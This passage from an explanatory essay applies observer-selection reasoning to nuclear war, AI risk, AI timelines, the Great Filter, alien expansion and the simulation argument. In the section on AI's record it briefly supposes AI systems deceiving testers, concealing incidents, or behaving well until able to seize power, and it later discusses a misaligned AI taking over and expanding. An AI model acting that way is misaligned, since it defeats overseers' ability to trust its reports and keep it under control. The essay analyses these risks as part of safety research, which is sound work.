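These limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so they don't cover nuclear weapons. Some people have applied the anthropic shadow to the Cold War, and *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) describes their argument. Mutually assured destruction (MAD) is the idea that neither side will attack because both would be destroyed. They argue that if a nuclear war would have left nobody to look back on it, we can't use our survival as evidence that deterrence worked.

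But most nuclear wars would have left many survivors. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it eliminated virtually all humans, across the wide range of environments we live in, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 0.1 per cent of nuclear wars would cause extinction. If so, 999 out of 1,000 nuclear wars would leave people who knew that deterrence had failed.

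A war that killed a large part of humanity would still reduce the number of observers, which creates a weaker selection effect. The chance of 40 years without war is 45 per cent if the yearly risk is 2 per cent, and 92 per cent if it is 0.2 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 2.1 in favour of the lower risk. If a war would halve the population, the ratio falls only to 1.6, even under the assumptions most favourable to an anthropic shadow: SSA, many similar worlds, and a reference class of people alive at the same date.

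The update was small to begin with because 40 years is a short time. If the yearly risk of war had been 10 per cent, we would have had only a 1.5 per cent chance of avoiding war for that long. The absence of war is therefore strong evidence against a risk that high, but it can't distinguish moderate risks from low ones.

Near misses provide more data, and nobody's existence depends on their absence. The yearly risk of war is roughly

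near misses per year × chance that a near miss leads to war

The first number comes from counting near misses. As with Jacob's dog, the fact that none led to war doesn't change that count, but it is evidence about the second number. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If there had been ten crises, each with a one in three chance of war, we would have had only a 1.7 per cent chance of avoiding war in all of them. Most near misses were probably less dangerous than that.

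Near misses are therefore better evidence than survival about how often dangerous situations arise, but they aren't enough on their own to estimate the risk of war. Governments may keep some secret, and when one safeguard fails and another works, it is hard to tell how close the disaster was.

Even a small chance of extinction from nuclear war can exceed the natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate the risk of extinction in 1962 from Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of nuclear war, assuming that such a war would have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction. The result is more than four times their upper limit on the natural risk, which is 1 in 14,000 per year.

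### What AI's record can tell us

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose AI systems have been capable of causing human extinction for three years. Even if the risk were 54 per cent a year, we would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving. The same 10 per cent standard that puts the risk of natural extinction below 1 in 87,000 a year therefore puts the risk from AI only below about 1 in 2. This calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, but AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, and a safe record with weaker systems may be poor evidence about stronger ones.

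Particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy Earth, have a natural counterpart that advanced AI lacks. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, so Tegmark and Bostrom could use their limit on natural catastrophes to put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

Selection does not explain this lack of data. If an AI system had killed a million people, billions would have survived to notice, so we can be confident this has not happened. Even human extinction might leave some observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a machine can count as an observer here if it can estimate the risk, so AI systems that outlived us could look back on the catastrophe.

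Selection does not hide non-fatal incidents either. If an AI system deceives its testers or helps someone attack a power grid, the investigators would have existed whether or not it happened. They can therefore estimate how often safeguards fail by counting such incidents, without an anthropic correction.

They do have to allow for ordinary biases. Companies may not report incidents, and AI systems may conceal them. Small incidents may also be a poor guide to large ones, because a system that intended to seize power might behave well until it expected to succeed. A lack of incidents would then be less reassuring than it looks. Better testing and reporting could help with these biases, but could not help if selection were the problem.

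akarlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, extends the shadow into the future. The essay supposes that advanced AI is close and likely to kill everyone, while most observers belong to histories in which humanity survives. It concludes that we should take seriously the prospect of a lesser disaster that delays AI, such as a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of advanced chips.

The essay assumes without argument that this extension is valid. Our existence today can be evidence about disasters that would already have prevented it, but we would exist today whether or not AI kills us in 2030. To reach the essay's conclusion, we have to regard ourselves as random draws from a class that includes future observers. The doomsday argument uses the same assumption to make long futures *less* likely, because we would be surprisingly early in them. akarlin avoids this result by supposing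 that surviving civilisations remember or simulate people like us, so the prediction depends on our being the kind of people who might be simulated.

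## What does observer selection imply for AI timelines and AI risk?

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about AI, so people have looked instead at the evolution of intelligence on Earth and the absence of any sign of it elsewhere. If intelligence evolved easily, engineers might also find it easy to build. If civilisations like ours are common but we see no others, something may usually stop them before they become detectable, and AI is an obvious candidate. Both inferences have to allow for observation selection, as does a newer argument that aliens would use most of our share of the universe if we died out.

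### Evolution as a proof of concept

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too, and soon. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of this argument. In the general version, evolution's success shows that algorithms for intelligence are not extremely hard to find, so engineers should be able to find one too. In the more specific version, engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. Simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take a machine performing between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending partly on how detailed the model neurons are. The fastest supercomputer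 at the time performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computing power needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Suppose that intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If the universe is large enough, intelligent beings exist in both cases, and all those who evolved find that intelligence evolved on their planet. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, this observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two hypotheses, and the same selection effect prevents us from inferring how easily life begins.

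Under SIA the ratio is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in favour of easy intelligence. Even if all the other evidence favoured hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, Shulman and Bostrom point out, an SIA user should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was wrong. This is the Presumptuous Philosopher again, now with opinions about computer science. (SIA does not favour the very easiest hypotheses, because if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilisations would appear as late in their planet's life as ours did.)

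### Octopuses, crows and elephants

People who reject SIA can still look for evidence that isn't subject to the selection effect, such as whether any of the steps needed for human intelligence happened more than once or in other branches of the tree of life. Our existence guarantees only that each step happened at least once among our own ancestors.

Some steps toward intelligence apparently evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about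 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in intelligence. Evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system therefore probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

This evidence leaves open how hard the first and last steps toward human intelligence were. The shared ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once, and it may have had some obscure genetic feature that made later intelligence possible. Octopus brains might also work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence, just as chess programs play superbly but can do nothing else. No other living species has reached our level, which could mean that the last steps are very hard, or only that the first species to complete them takes over the planet and prevents others from doing the same.

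The timing of evolutionary transitions provides a little evidence about their difficulty. On the hard-steps model, very improbable transitions should be spread widely over Earth's history, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the model puts no limit on how improbable that one was. Under SSA, the evidence therefore makes many kinds of difficulty unlikely, but the final step, from clever animal to human, could still have been almost impossible.

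### Measuring AI directly

Indirect evidence of this kind was useful in 2012 because nobody had built an AI system with broad abilities. Researchers can now test such systems on tasks that people do and other animals do not.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this with "time horizons". Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

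Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The exact time horizons are less certain than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a tenfold increase is also much easier for AI from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

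A bigger question is how well these tasks represent real work. Faisal also reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own use, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's tests with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. If AI performance on real work were following the same trend as performance on the tests, a gap of that size would put it about a year and a half behind, but Naam finds that it is improving more slowly.

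Other evidence points to faster change. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes moving towards shorter timelines after an earlier METR report, because AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised.

These disagreements matter a lot for forecasts of the next few years, but evidence from evolution does almost nothing to resolve them. The animal evidence left open whether the step from clever animals to humans was nearly impossible, and programming and mathematics came only after that step. Suppose that in 2012 you saw a 50 per cent chance that intelligence was too hard for engineers to develop this century. Suppose also that today's systems had a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing if that was true and a 1 in 10 chance otherwise. Their existence then lowers your 50 per cent to about 1 per cent.

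These models learned from human writing, so they depended on the intelligence whose origin is in question. Their success therefore isn't good evidence about how often intelligence evolves on other planets. But this dependence makes no difference to AI timelines, because engineers have human writing. They also didn't need the computing power to rerun evolution. The choice between SSA and SIA no longer affects how soon a careful person should expect human-level AI.

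### The Great Filter

In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever makes it rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. His argument starts from the absence of any such civilisation in our sky. Let *N* be the number of suitable planets we could observe, *p* the chance that a planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and *q* the chance that such a civilisation then expands visibly. Since we see no one,

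*N* × *p* × *q* is probably not much greater than 1

*N* is enormous, so *p* or *q* must be tiny. If *p* is tiny, the filter is behind us and we have been very lucky. If *q* is tiny, the filter is ahead of us and we probably won't expand. Finding that life had begun independently on Mars would therefore be partly bad news. The origin of life would look like a much weaker candidate for the early filter, so more of the improbability would have to lie in later steps, possibly including ones we have not yet taken.

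Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA implies the filter is in our future. Two hypotheses about a trillion planets illustrate the argument. On the early-filter hypothesis, one planet in a trillion reaches our stage, and every civilisation at our stage expands. On the late-filter hypothesis, one planet in a million reaches our stage, and one civilisation in a million expands. Both predict about one expanding civilisation, so the absence of visible aliens barely favours either. But the late-filter hypothesis predicts a million times as many civilisations at our stage, so under SIA, someone who initially gave it a probability of 0.1 per cent should raise that to 99.9 per cent.

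Under SSA, the result depends on the reference class. If the class contains only civilisations at our stage, all of them see a silent sky on either hypothesis, so the probability stays at 0.1 per cent. If it also includes the vast populations of civilisations that expand, people at our stage make up a far larger share of the class when the filter is late. SSA then gives much the same pessimistic answer as SIA, through a form of the doomsday argument.

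### Why hostile AI is a poor filter

For AI to be the filter ahead of us, it would have to destroy nearly every civilisation and then almost never expand visibly itself, because *q* is the chance of visible expansion by anyone, including machines. An AI system able to defeat its makers could probably build spacecraft as well, and almost any ambitious goal would give it a use for more matter and energy. We would then see the AI's expansion instead of its makers'.

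Wars or pandemics that leave nothing capable of expanding fit the silence better, as do harmless explanations, such as interstellar travel being practically impossible. Shulman and Bostrom report that Grace concluded the Great Filter and SIA together should *lower* our confidence that AI will become powerful enough to travel between the stars. They add that how much it should fall depends on how plausible the other explanations are.

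If the Great Filter is behind us, hardly any other civilization has ever built an AI system, so the silence of the sky is no evidence of what such systems do. The silence counts against AI as the explanation for missing aliens, but it gives someone who thinks we are alone no reason to think our own AI is any safer.

SIA's pessimism largely cancels out in decisions about the long-term future. If the filter is late, there are a million times as many civilisations in our position, but each has only a millionth of the chance to expand, so averting one disaster on Earth does only a millionth as much for the long term. Someone who started with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of an early filter should therefore plan for the long term much as she did before, even if SIA has convinced her that the filter is ahead. The two effects would not cancel if she knew what the filter was and could remove it, but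 she cannot learn what it is from the argument.

For people who care mainly about those alive today, it matters what kind of late filter lies ahead. It might be a catastrophe in the next century, or space travel might never work, which would harm nobody now living. SIA favours both possibilities equally if they leave equal numbers of civilisations at our stage, so judging between them still depends on the ordinary evidence about each possibility.

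### Machines that fill the universe

The sky could look empty even if an expanding AI existed, provided it moved fast enough. If we ignore the expansion of space, machines that set out from a billion light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about 10 million years after the first light from their departure. Very few observers would live during that interval and see the machines approaching, and observers the machines had already reached might not have survived.

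Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how rare such machines must be. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 had argued that self-replicating probes could cross our galaxy in far less time than it has existed, so their absence suggests that nobody in it ever launched any. Kipping applies the idea to the whole universe. In his model, galaxies launch waves of machines at a constant average rate λ, and each wave spreads as a sphere and stops new observers from arising in the galaxies it reaches. The share of galaxies reached by today is

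*f* = 1 − e^(−*k*λ)

where *k* depends on the speed of the waves, the date when the first could start and the expansion of the universe. If the waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is full today if one galaxy in a million has ever launched one. Close to the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. Because the formula is exponential, it takes only about ten times as many launches to fill 99.9 per cent.

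Under SSA, our existence in an empty region is compatible with any value of *f*, because an infinite universe always has some gaps, and observers live in them. To apply SIA, Kipping assumes that civilisations are more common where launches are more common. The number of observers is then proportional to λ, which determines how many civilisations arise, times e^(−*k*λ), the share of space still free for them. This product peaks at *k*λ = 1, so SIA favours a universe about 63 per cent full. If nothing suppressed observers, SIA would favour a crowded universe, which seems to conflict with what we see. Kipping therefore takes SIA as tacit support for the existence of expanding machines, though he accepts that other explanations are possible.

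The 63 per cent figure depends on a fixed ratio of civilisations to launches. If the chance *q* that a civilisation launches machines can vary too, a smaller *q* lets more civilisations arise before space fills up, so SIA favours the smallest possible *q*. That leads back to Grace's late filter. The model shows how few launches would be enough to fill space, but not how likely a launch is, so it doesn't help estimate the danger from our own AI.

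### Grabby aliens

Hanson and three colleagues published a more detailed model in 2021. Their "grabby" aliens expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model is meant to explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. If intelligence needs *n* hard steps, a planet's chance of completing them grows as its habitable time to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some stars will burn for trillions of years, and if planets around them can support life, nearly all civilisations should appear in the far future.

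Grabby aliens would explain why we appeared so early. Civilisations like ours can't arise once grabby aliens have taken all the available space, so they have to appear early.

The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, and the speed at which they expand. Hanson and his colleagues estimated the number of steps from Earth's history and the rate by treating our date as typical. They concluded that grabby civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light because we don't see any. On these assumptions, such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and if we expand we should meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

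Each of these inputs is open to challenge. Mills and colleagues have shown that evolution may not have needed hard steps, and Kipping thinks that relying on them has reduced the model's impact. If planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly lifeless, our date is not very early and there is less to explain. Treating our date as typical also assumes SSA, or something close to it, with civilisations at our stage as the reference class. The estimates are best read as conditional on our being early and hard steps being real.

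### Who would use our share?

If other civilisations are going to fill the universe anyway, our extinction might be a smaller loss to the universe than it seems. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (Riché, 2025) tries to estimate how much smaller.

The answer depends on how you weigh possible worlds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose these two worlds are equally likely.

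| | Lonely world | Crowded world |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations exactly like ours | 1 | 1,000 |
| Resources each of them would use | 100 | 10 |
| Resources left unused if one dies out | 100 | 1 |

In the crowded world, the other nine units go to neighbours of a different kind. If you count only what our own civilisation does and keep the two worlds at even odds, our extinction wastes 101 of the 110 units at stake, and others would recover only the remaining 8 per cent.

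If you follow evidential decision theory, you should treat your choice as evidence about what others like you will choose. In the crowded world, your choice is evidence of a thousand identical ones, so that world matters a thousand times more. The waste is then 1,100 units out of 10,100, and others recover 89 per cent. SIA gives the same figure without evidential decision theory, because it makes the crowded world a thousand times more probable. Using both would count the copies twice. Under SSA, with civilisations at our stage as the reference class, the two worlds remain equally likely and the figure stays at 8 per cent unless you count the copies' choices.

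Riché took estimates from two earlier models. In Lukas Finnveden's 2019 model, each copy of our civilisation would get about 5 per cent of the universe it could reach. Without that copy, 36 per cent of its share would go unused and others would recover the remaining 64 per cent. Tristan Cook's 2022 model puts the recovered portion at 84 per cent, which is Riché's best guess. Under causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of your own action, Riché finds the idea mostly incorrect.

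If the 84 per cent figure is right and other civilisations would use the resources about as well as we would, preventing extinction does only 16 per cent as much long-term good as it first appears to. Riché therefore treats the scale of such work as at least 84 per cent smaller under evidential decision theory. This reduction does not apply to work that would make the future better if we survive.

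AI is an important exception, because a misaligned system that killed everyone and then expanded would take our share of space, whereas an equally deadly pandemic would leave it to neighbouring civilisations. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, Riché therefore gives more weight to stopping such a system from reaching space. If the AI's use of the resources were worthless, its takeover would destroy about six times as much value as the pandemic, or about three times as much on the 64 per cent estimate.

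### How far to discount extinction

The assumption about values is the easiest to doubt. Let *r* be the share of resources that others recover and *v* the value they create from each unit, compared with what we would create. The part of our long-term value that extinction destroys is

1 − *r* × *v*

With *r* at 0.84 and *v* at 1, extinction destroys 16 per cent of the future's value, but with *v* at 0.5 it destroys 58 per cent. If most aliens would fill space with something worthless, extinction destroys all of the value, and if they would fill it with suffering, the loss is even greater. Riché assumes that we are probably not special, which is a reasonable first guess, but nobody has observed an alien civilisation, and we already disagree about what a good human future would be.

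The value of *r* is also uncertain. Neighbours would arrive later than we would, and some of the resources might have decayed by then. But Earth should stay habitable for a billion years or more, so even if there are no aliens, another intelligent species might evolve here and use our share. Riché thinks this could greatly increase the estimate. Riché also suggests that people who are unsure about decision theory should mostly follow the evidential answer, because it involves so many more agents. Many people would object to choosing which theory to act on by the size of the stakes.

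The discount applies only to the use of distant galaxies. More than eight billion people would die if humanity went extinct, and aliens could not make up for any of those deaths.

Riché's argument is still the only one of these that changes a decision today. The evolution argument no longer changes timelines, and the Great Filter barely changes long-term priorities. Suppose you give 30 per cent weight to counting copies, take *r* as 0.84 and *v* as 0.5, and assume nothing would be recovered otherwise. On a simple average, preventing extinction loses about 13 per cent of its long-term value, and preventing takeover by an expanding AI becomes about 14 per cent more valuable than preventing an equally likely extinction by pandemic. That could tip a close decision between two grants, but estimates of how likely each disaster is differ by far more than 14 per cent.

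## If we might be living in a simulation, what should change?

The usual case for protecting humanity's long-term future is that our descendants could settle distant galaxies. In 2003 Bostrom argued that we may be living in a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation, in which case those galaxies may not exist. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives a "substantial probability" to our being in a simulation. The argument is better than it first sounds, but it recommends hardly anything about AI that people didn't already have good reason to do. Its largest proposed effect is to shrink the advantage of long-term over short-term work, and on the best-known calculation long-term work still has a large advantage.

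### Three alternatives

Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has developed the powerful technologies that physics seems to allow. An ancestor simulation is a simulation that such a civilisation runs of its own earlier history, or a variation on it, in enough detail for the people inside to be conscious. He argues that at least one of these is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become posthuman.
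2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let *p* be the share of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman, *i* the share of those that run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If every simulation contains about as many people as the history it copies, there are *p* × *i* × *N* simulated people for each real one. The simulated fraction of all people is then

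(*p* × *i* × *N*)/(*p* × *i* × *N* + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred posthuman civilisations runs simulations, and each one that does runs a million. Then there are 100 simulated people for each real one, so 99 per cent of people are simulated.

*N* could be much larger than a million. Bostrom estimated that simulating the mental life of everyone in human history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Such a computer could simulate human history a million times every second. If each willing civilisation ran a trillion simulations, real people would outnumber simulated people only if fewer than one civilisation in a trillion survived and chose to run them.

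The last step applies this fraction to your own case. If 99 per cent of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing in your experience shows which group you belong to, you should be 99 per cent confident that you are simulated. A common objection is that we could be an early generation, living before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom replies that the simulated people can't tell which generation they are in either, so if everyone guessed that they came first, almost everyone would be wrong.

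In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) corrected an error in the original formula. The original formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations have had about as many people as those that don't. Carlsmith gives an extreme example in which one civilisation has ten people and runs a thousand simulations of its history, while another has a billion people and runs none. By the formula, 99.8 per cent of all people are simulated, but the true figure is about 1 in 100,000.

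One way to repair the argument is to assume that the two kinds of civilisation don't differ in population by more than a factor of a million. This assumes little. If simulating civilisations have 100 billion people before they become posthuman, the assumption fails only if the others have more than 100 million billion. With 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that number would take about 100 million years. The other repair is to count only people at our own point in history, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the invention of a certain computer chip. No history contains more than one such person, however long it lasts.

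The argument makes two further assumptions that are harder to check. The first is that a computer program can have conscious experiences like ours, which many philosophers accept but nobody has shown. The second is that the number of people is finite, because otherwise the argument faces the measure problem. Bostrom suggests counting the people inside a sphere and letting the sphere grow without limit, but this is only one possible measure.

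### The argument and the conclusion

You can accept all this without believing we are in a simulation, because the first or second alternative may be true. Bostrom says people often accept the argument and then tell him the right alternative is obvious, but they pick different ones. He thinks we have no strong evidence for any of them. In 2008 he put the probability that we are simulated at roughly 20 per cent, though he now avoids giving a number. David Chalmers has suggested about 25 per cent. These figures mostly reflect how people divide their confidence among the three alternatives when they have little evidence, and an equal division would give 33 per cent.

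New evidence could change how probable it is that we live in a simulation. If we discovered a danger that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, it would become more probable that almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run such simulations, and less probable that we are in one. If we came close to technological maturity without meeting such a danger, the reverse would happen.

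High estimates of AI risk don't clearly make a simulation less likely, because an AI system that destroyed its makers could run simulations of them afterwards. Only disasters that leave nothing able to run simulations clearly support the first alternative. Hostile AI is a poor candidate for such a disaster, and for the Great Filter, because the AI could outlast its makers.

### Does the argument undermine itself?

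Bostrom bases his estimates of computing power on physics, but if we live in a simulation, our physics may describe only the simulation. Birch makes a related objection in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*. We learn about the limits of computers from the same sciences that give us reason to believe the stars are real, so it seems arbitrary to trust those sciences about computers and doubt them about stars.

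Bostrom answers the first objection by arguing that one of the three alternatives is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the third alternative is true, and if we are not, our physics describes the real world and the original argument applies. This defends the argument, but it doesn't help anyone decide how probable the third alternative is.

Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger without claims about computing power. In his version, you can't reasonably believe both that almost everyone with experiences broadly like yours is simulated and that you are not. If you give a 20 per cent chance to a world in which simulated people outnumber real ones by 999,999 to 1, you can give at most a one in five million chance to living in that world as a real person.

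He supports this with a thought experiment. You are a scientist in a white room with a button that will create a billion simulated people whose experiences exactly match yours, including standing in front of the button. For them, pressing it does nothing. As you are about to press it, it is hard to feel confident that you are the original. If the copying is slightly imperfect, so that each copy sees different random specks of light, that should make no real difference, because your specks are as likely to appear to a copy as to the original. Similarly, the books on your shelf are no evidence that you are real, even though future simulations won't reproduce those exact books.

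This argument is convincing, and it avoids the worst problem with reference classes, because it applies to any group for which the rest of your evidence is equally likely whether or not you are simulated. It is less clear which groups those are. Carlsmith imagines a government that promises to simulate only squid people with tentacles. You have hands, so you might conclude that you aren't simulated. He suspects that this doesn't follow, because some other species may have simulated humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid people. He admits that this is counterintuitive and that he doesn't know where the argument stops applying.

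Carlsmith's version also lets you choose between raising the probability that you are simulated and lowering the probability that simulated people are common. Lowering the second probability only to avoid the conclusion seems dogmatic, like deciding that the button must be broken because otherwise you would probably be a copy.

### Could anyone afford the simulations?

In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, or a coarse version of the Earth. He concluded that none of these simulations could be run in a universe with physics like ours.

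Bostrom replies that a simulation only has to look real to the people inside it. The simulators could leave out the interior of the Earth and most of the detail of distant stars until someone looked. If a physicist measured something more closely, the simulators could invent a plausible reading, and if anyone noticed a mistake, they could edit that person's memory. This seems a good answer even for Vazza's coarse simulation of Earth, which still has to match observations of high-energy particles, because faking a detector's output takes much less computation than calculating what the particles do.

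The other reply, which Vazza accepts as possible, is that the simulators' universe may have different physics that allows much more powerful computers. But Bostrom's reason for expecting simulators was that civilisations like ours could become able to run simulations. If known physics ruled that out, we could still be in a simulation, but we would have no evidence that simulators exist anywhere.

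### Nearly certain or nearly impossible

Thomas, who criticised the anthropic shadow, also argues in *Simulation Expectation* that we are almost certainly simulated. Suppose you think that if you are *not* simulated, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody will ever create simulated people like you, and a 1 per cent chance that they will outnumber real people by a billion to one. In the second kind of world, you are a billion times more likely to be simulated than real. Being simulated in such a world must therefore be ten million times more probable than being real in either kind, so even a 1 per cent forecast makes it almost certain that you are simulated.

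Carlsmith replies that the forecast came from someone who hadn't yet considered the simulation argument, so we needn't keep it. You could move the 1 per cent to the hypothesis that you are simulated and leave the other 99 per cent where it was. This is consistent, but strangely, the chance that our descendants will run all those simulations, *if we are real*, falls from 1 per cent to about one in 100 billion, though nobody has learned anything new about computers or about what our descendants will want. The Presumptuous Philosopher is similarly confident about physics without new physical evidence.

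Both responses are consistent with the same rule, but one makes it nearly certain that we live in a simulation and the other implies a 1 per cent chance. Estimates such as 20 or 25 per cent therefore depend heavily on which earlier beliefs a person chooses to keep.

Harris defends the second alternative in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*. A posthuman civilisation can't be sure that it isn't simulated. If it runs simulations whose inhabitants go on to run their own, the computers at the bottom level must run them all and will eventually run out of power. The bottom-level civilisation might also shut down any simulation that starts creating others. A civilisation that wants to survive therefore has a reason never to start running simulations. Harris adds that this restraint doesn't require an international agreement, as restraint with nuclear weapons might, because each civilisation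 is safer abstaining even if others don't.

Fear would make simulated people rare only if it deterred almost every posthuman civilisation. In the example in which one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and each willing one runs a million simulations, fear would have to stop more than 9,999 out of every 10,000 posthuman civilisations. If each willing one ran a trillion, fewer than one in ten billion could go ahead. Some civilisations, or some of the AI systems they build, may care more about the results of their simulations than about surviving.

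The fear would also tend to undermine itself, because if it deterred every civilisation from running simulations, no simulations would exist and nobody would have anything to fear. Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* describes a computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. The program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. If Margaret decides to run the program, she should conclude that she is almost certainly simulated and about to die. If she decides not to, she is probably the original and could have run it safely. Harris gives a good reason to raise the probability of the second alternative, but not to be confident in it.

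### An unlikely place in history

People who work on advanced AI often think they could affect everything that happens afterwards. If humanity has a long future, very few people will ever be in that position. Suppose 200 trillion people will ever live and we are among the ten billion most influential. The chance that a randomly chosen person is in that group is 1 in 20,000.

The philosopher William MacAskill treats this as a reason to doubt that we have so much influence. If he is right, it might be better to save money and build up knowledge for people who will have better opportunities. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that the improbability could instead be evidence against a long future. If only 200 billion people will ever live, the chance of being among the ten billion most influential is 1 in 20, a thousand times higher. This argument closely resembles the doomsday argument,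 and Mogensen accepts that we can avoid its conclusion by becoming much less confident that we are so influential.

A low starting probability may not matter much if the evidence is strong enough. You know which street you live on, for example, even though almost everyone on Earth lives somewhere else, and Carlsmith notes that evidence this strong is common. We have excellent evidence that we live before any human settlement of other stars, but much weaker evidence that our choices about AI will still make a difference millions of years later. MacAskill's doubt is therefore most reasonable when applied to claims about shaping the values of a distant civilisation, and least reasonable when applied to efforts to prevent extinction, because extinction is permanent.

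The forum post *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* offers a third explanation. It compares the first 1,000 people who tried to influence the arrival of superintelligent AI with the 100 billion people who have ever lived. A random person has a 1 in 100 million chance of being one of them. But a superintelligent AI might want to know what other AIs exist in the universe, as rivals or possible partners, and it could estimate this by simulating how such AIs arise. These simulations would repeatedly run the thoughts of the people who influenced those AIs. If one simulated person in 1,000 were in such a role, being in that role would favour a simulation by 100,000 to 1.

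That last number is invented, and the post admits that its account of why an AI would run these simulations is shaky. One reader asked why an AI would simulate entire human minds to study other AIs. Another pointed out that people in many fields believe they are about to shape history. Any life is improbable when described in enough detail, just as any particular number is improbable in a draw from a huge range. A feature of your life is good evidence that you are in a simulation only if you could have used the simulation hypothesis to pick it out before noticing it in yourself.

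Bostrom considers the same question for celebrities such as Elon Musk. Simulators may care more about famous people and simulate everyone else in too little detail to make them conscious. A very prominent person would then have an extra reason to suspect they are in a simulation. Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning "murky", and it is even weaker for an ordinary AI researcher, who is one of many thousands.

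### Short-term work in many simulations

Even if you think you are probably simulated, you might still act as if you were real, because your choices matter much more if you are. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) quotes Michael Vassar's joke that if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon.

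Tomasik replies that short-term work may also have enormous effects. If there are many simulations of Earth, and your simulated copies make the same decisions as you, then whenever you help someone, your copies do too. Long-term work gains much less from the copies. Simulating a civilisation that fills space would take a huge amount of computing power, so most simulations probably end before they reach that stage.

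The calculation compares the two kinds of work. Let *E* be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, and let *N* now stand for the amount that an average advanced civilisation's computers will produce. Three other numbers matter:

| Symbol | Meaning | Tomasik's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | How much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control | 10⁴ |
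| *D* | Discount for the difficulty of affecting the far future | 10⁻³ |
| *F* | Share of future experience that belongs to simulations of planets at about our stage | 10⁻⁶ |

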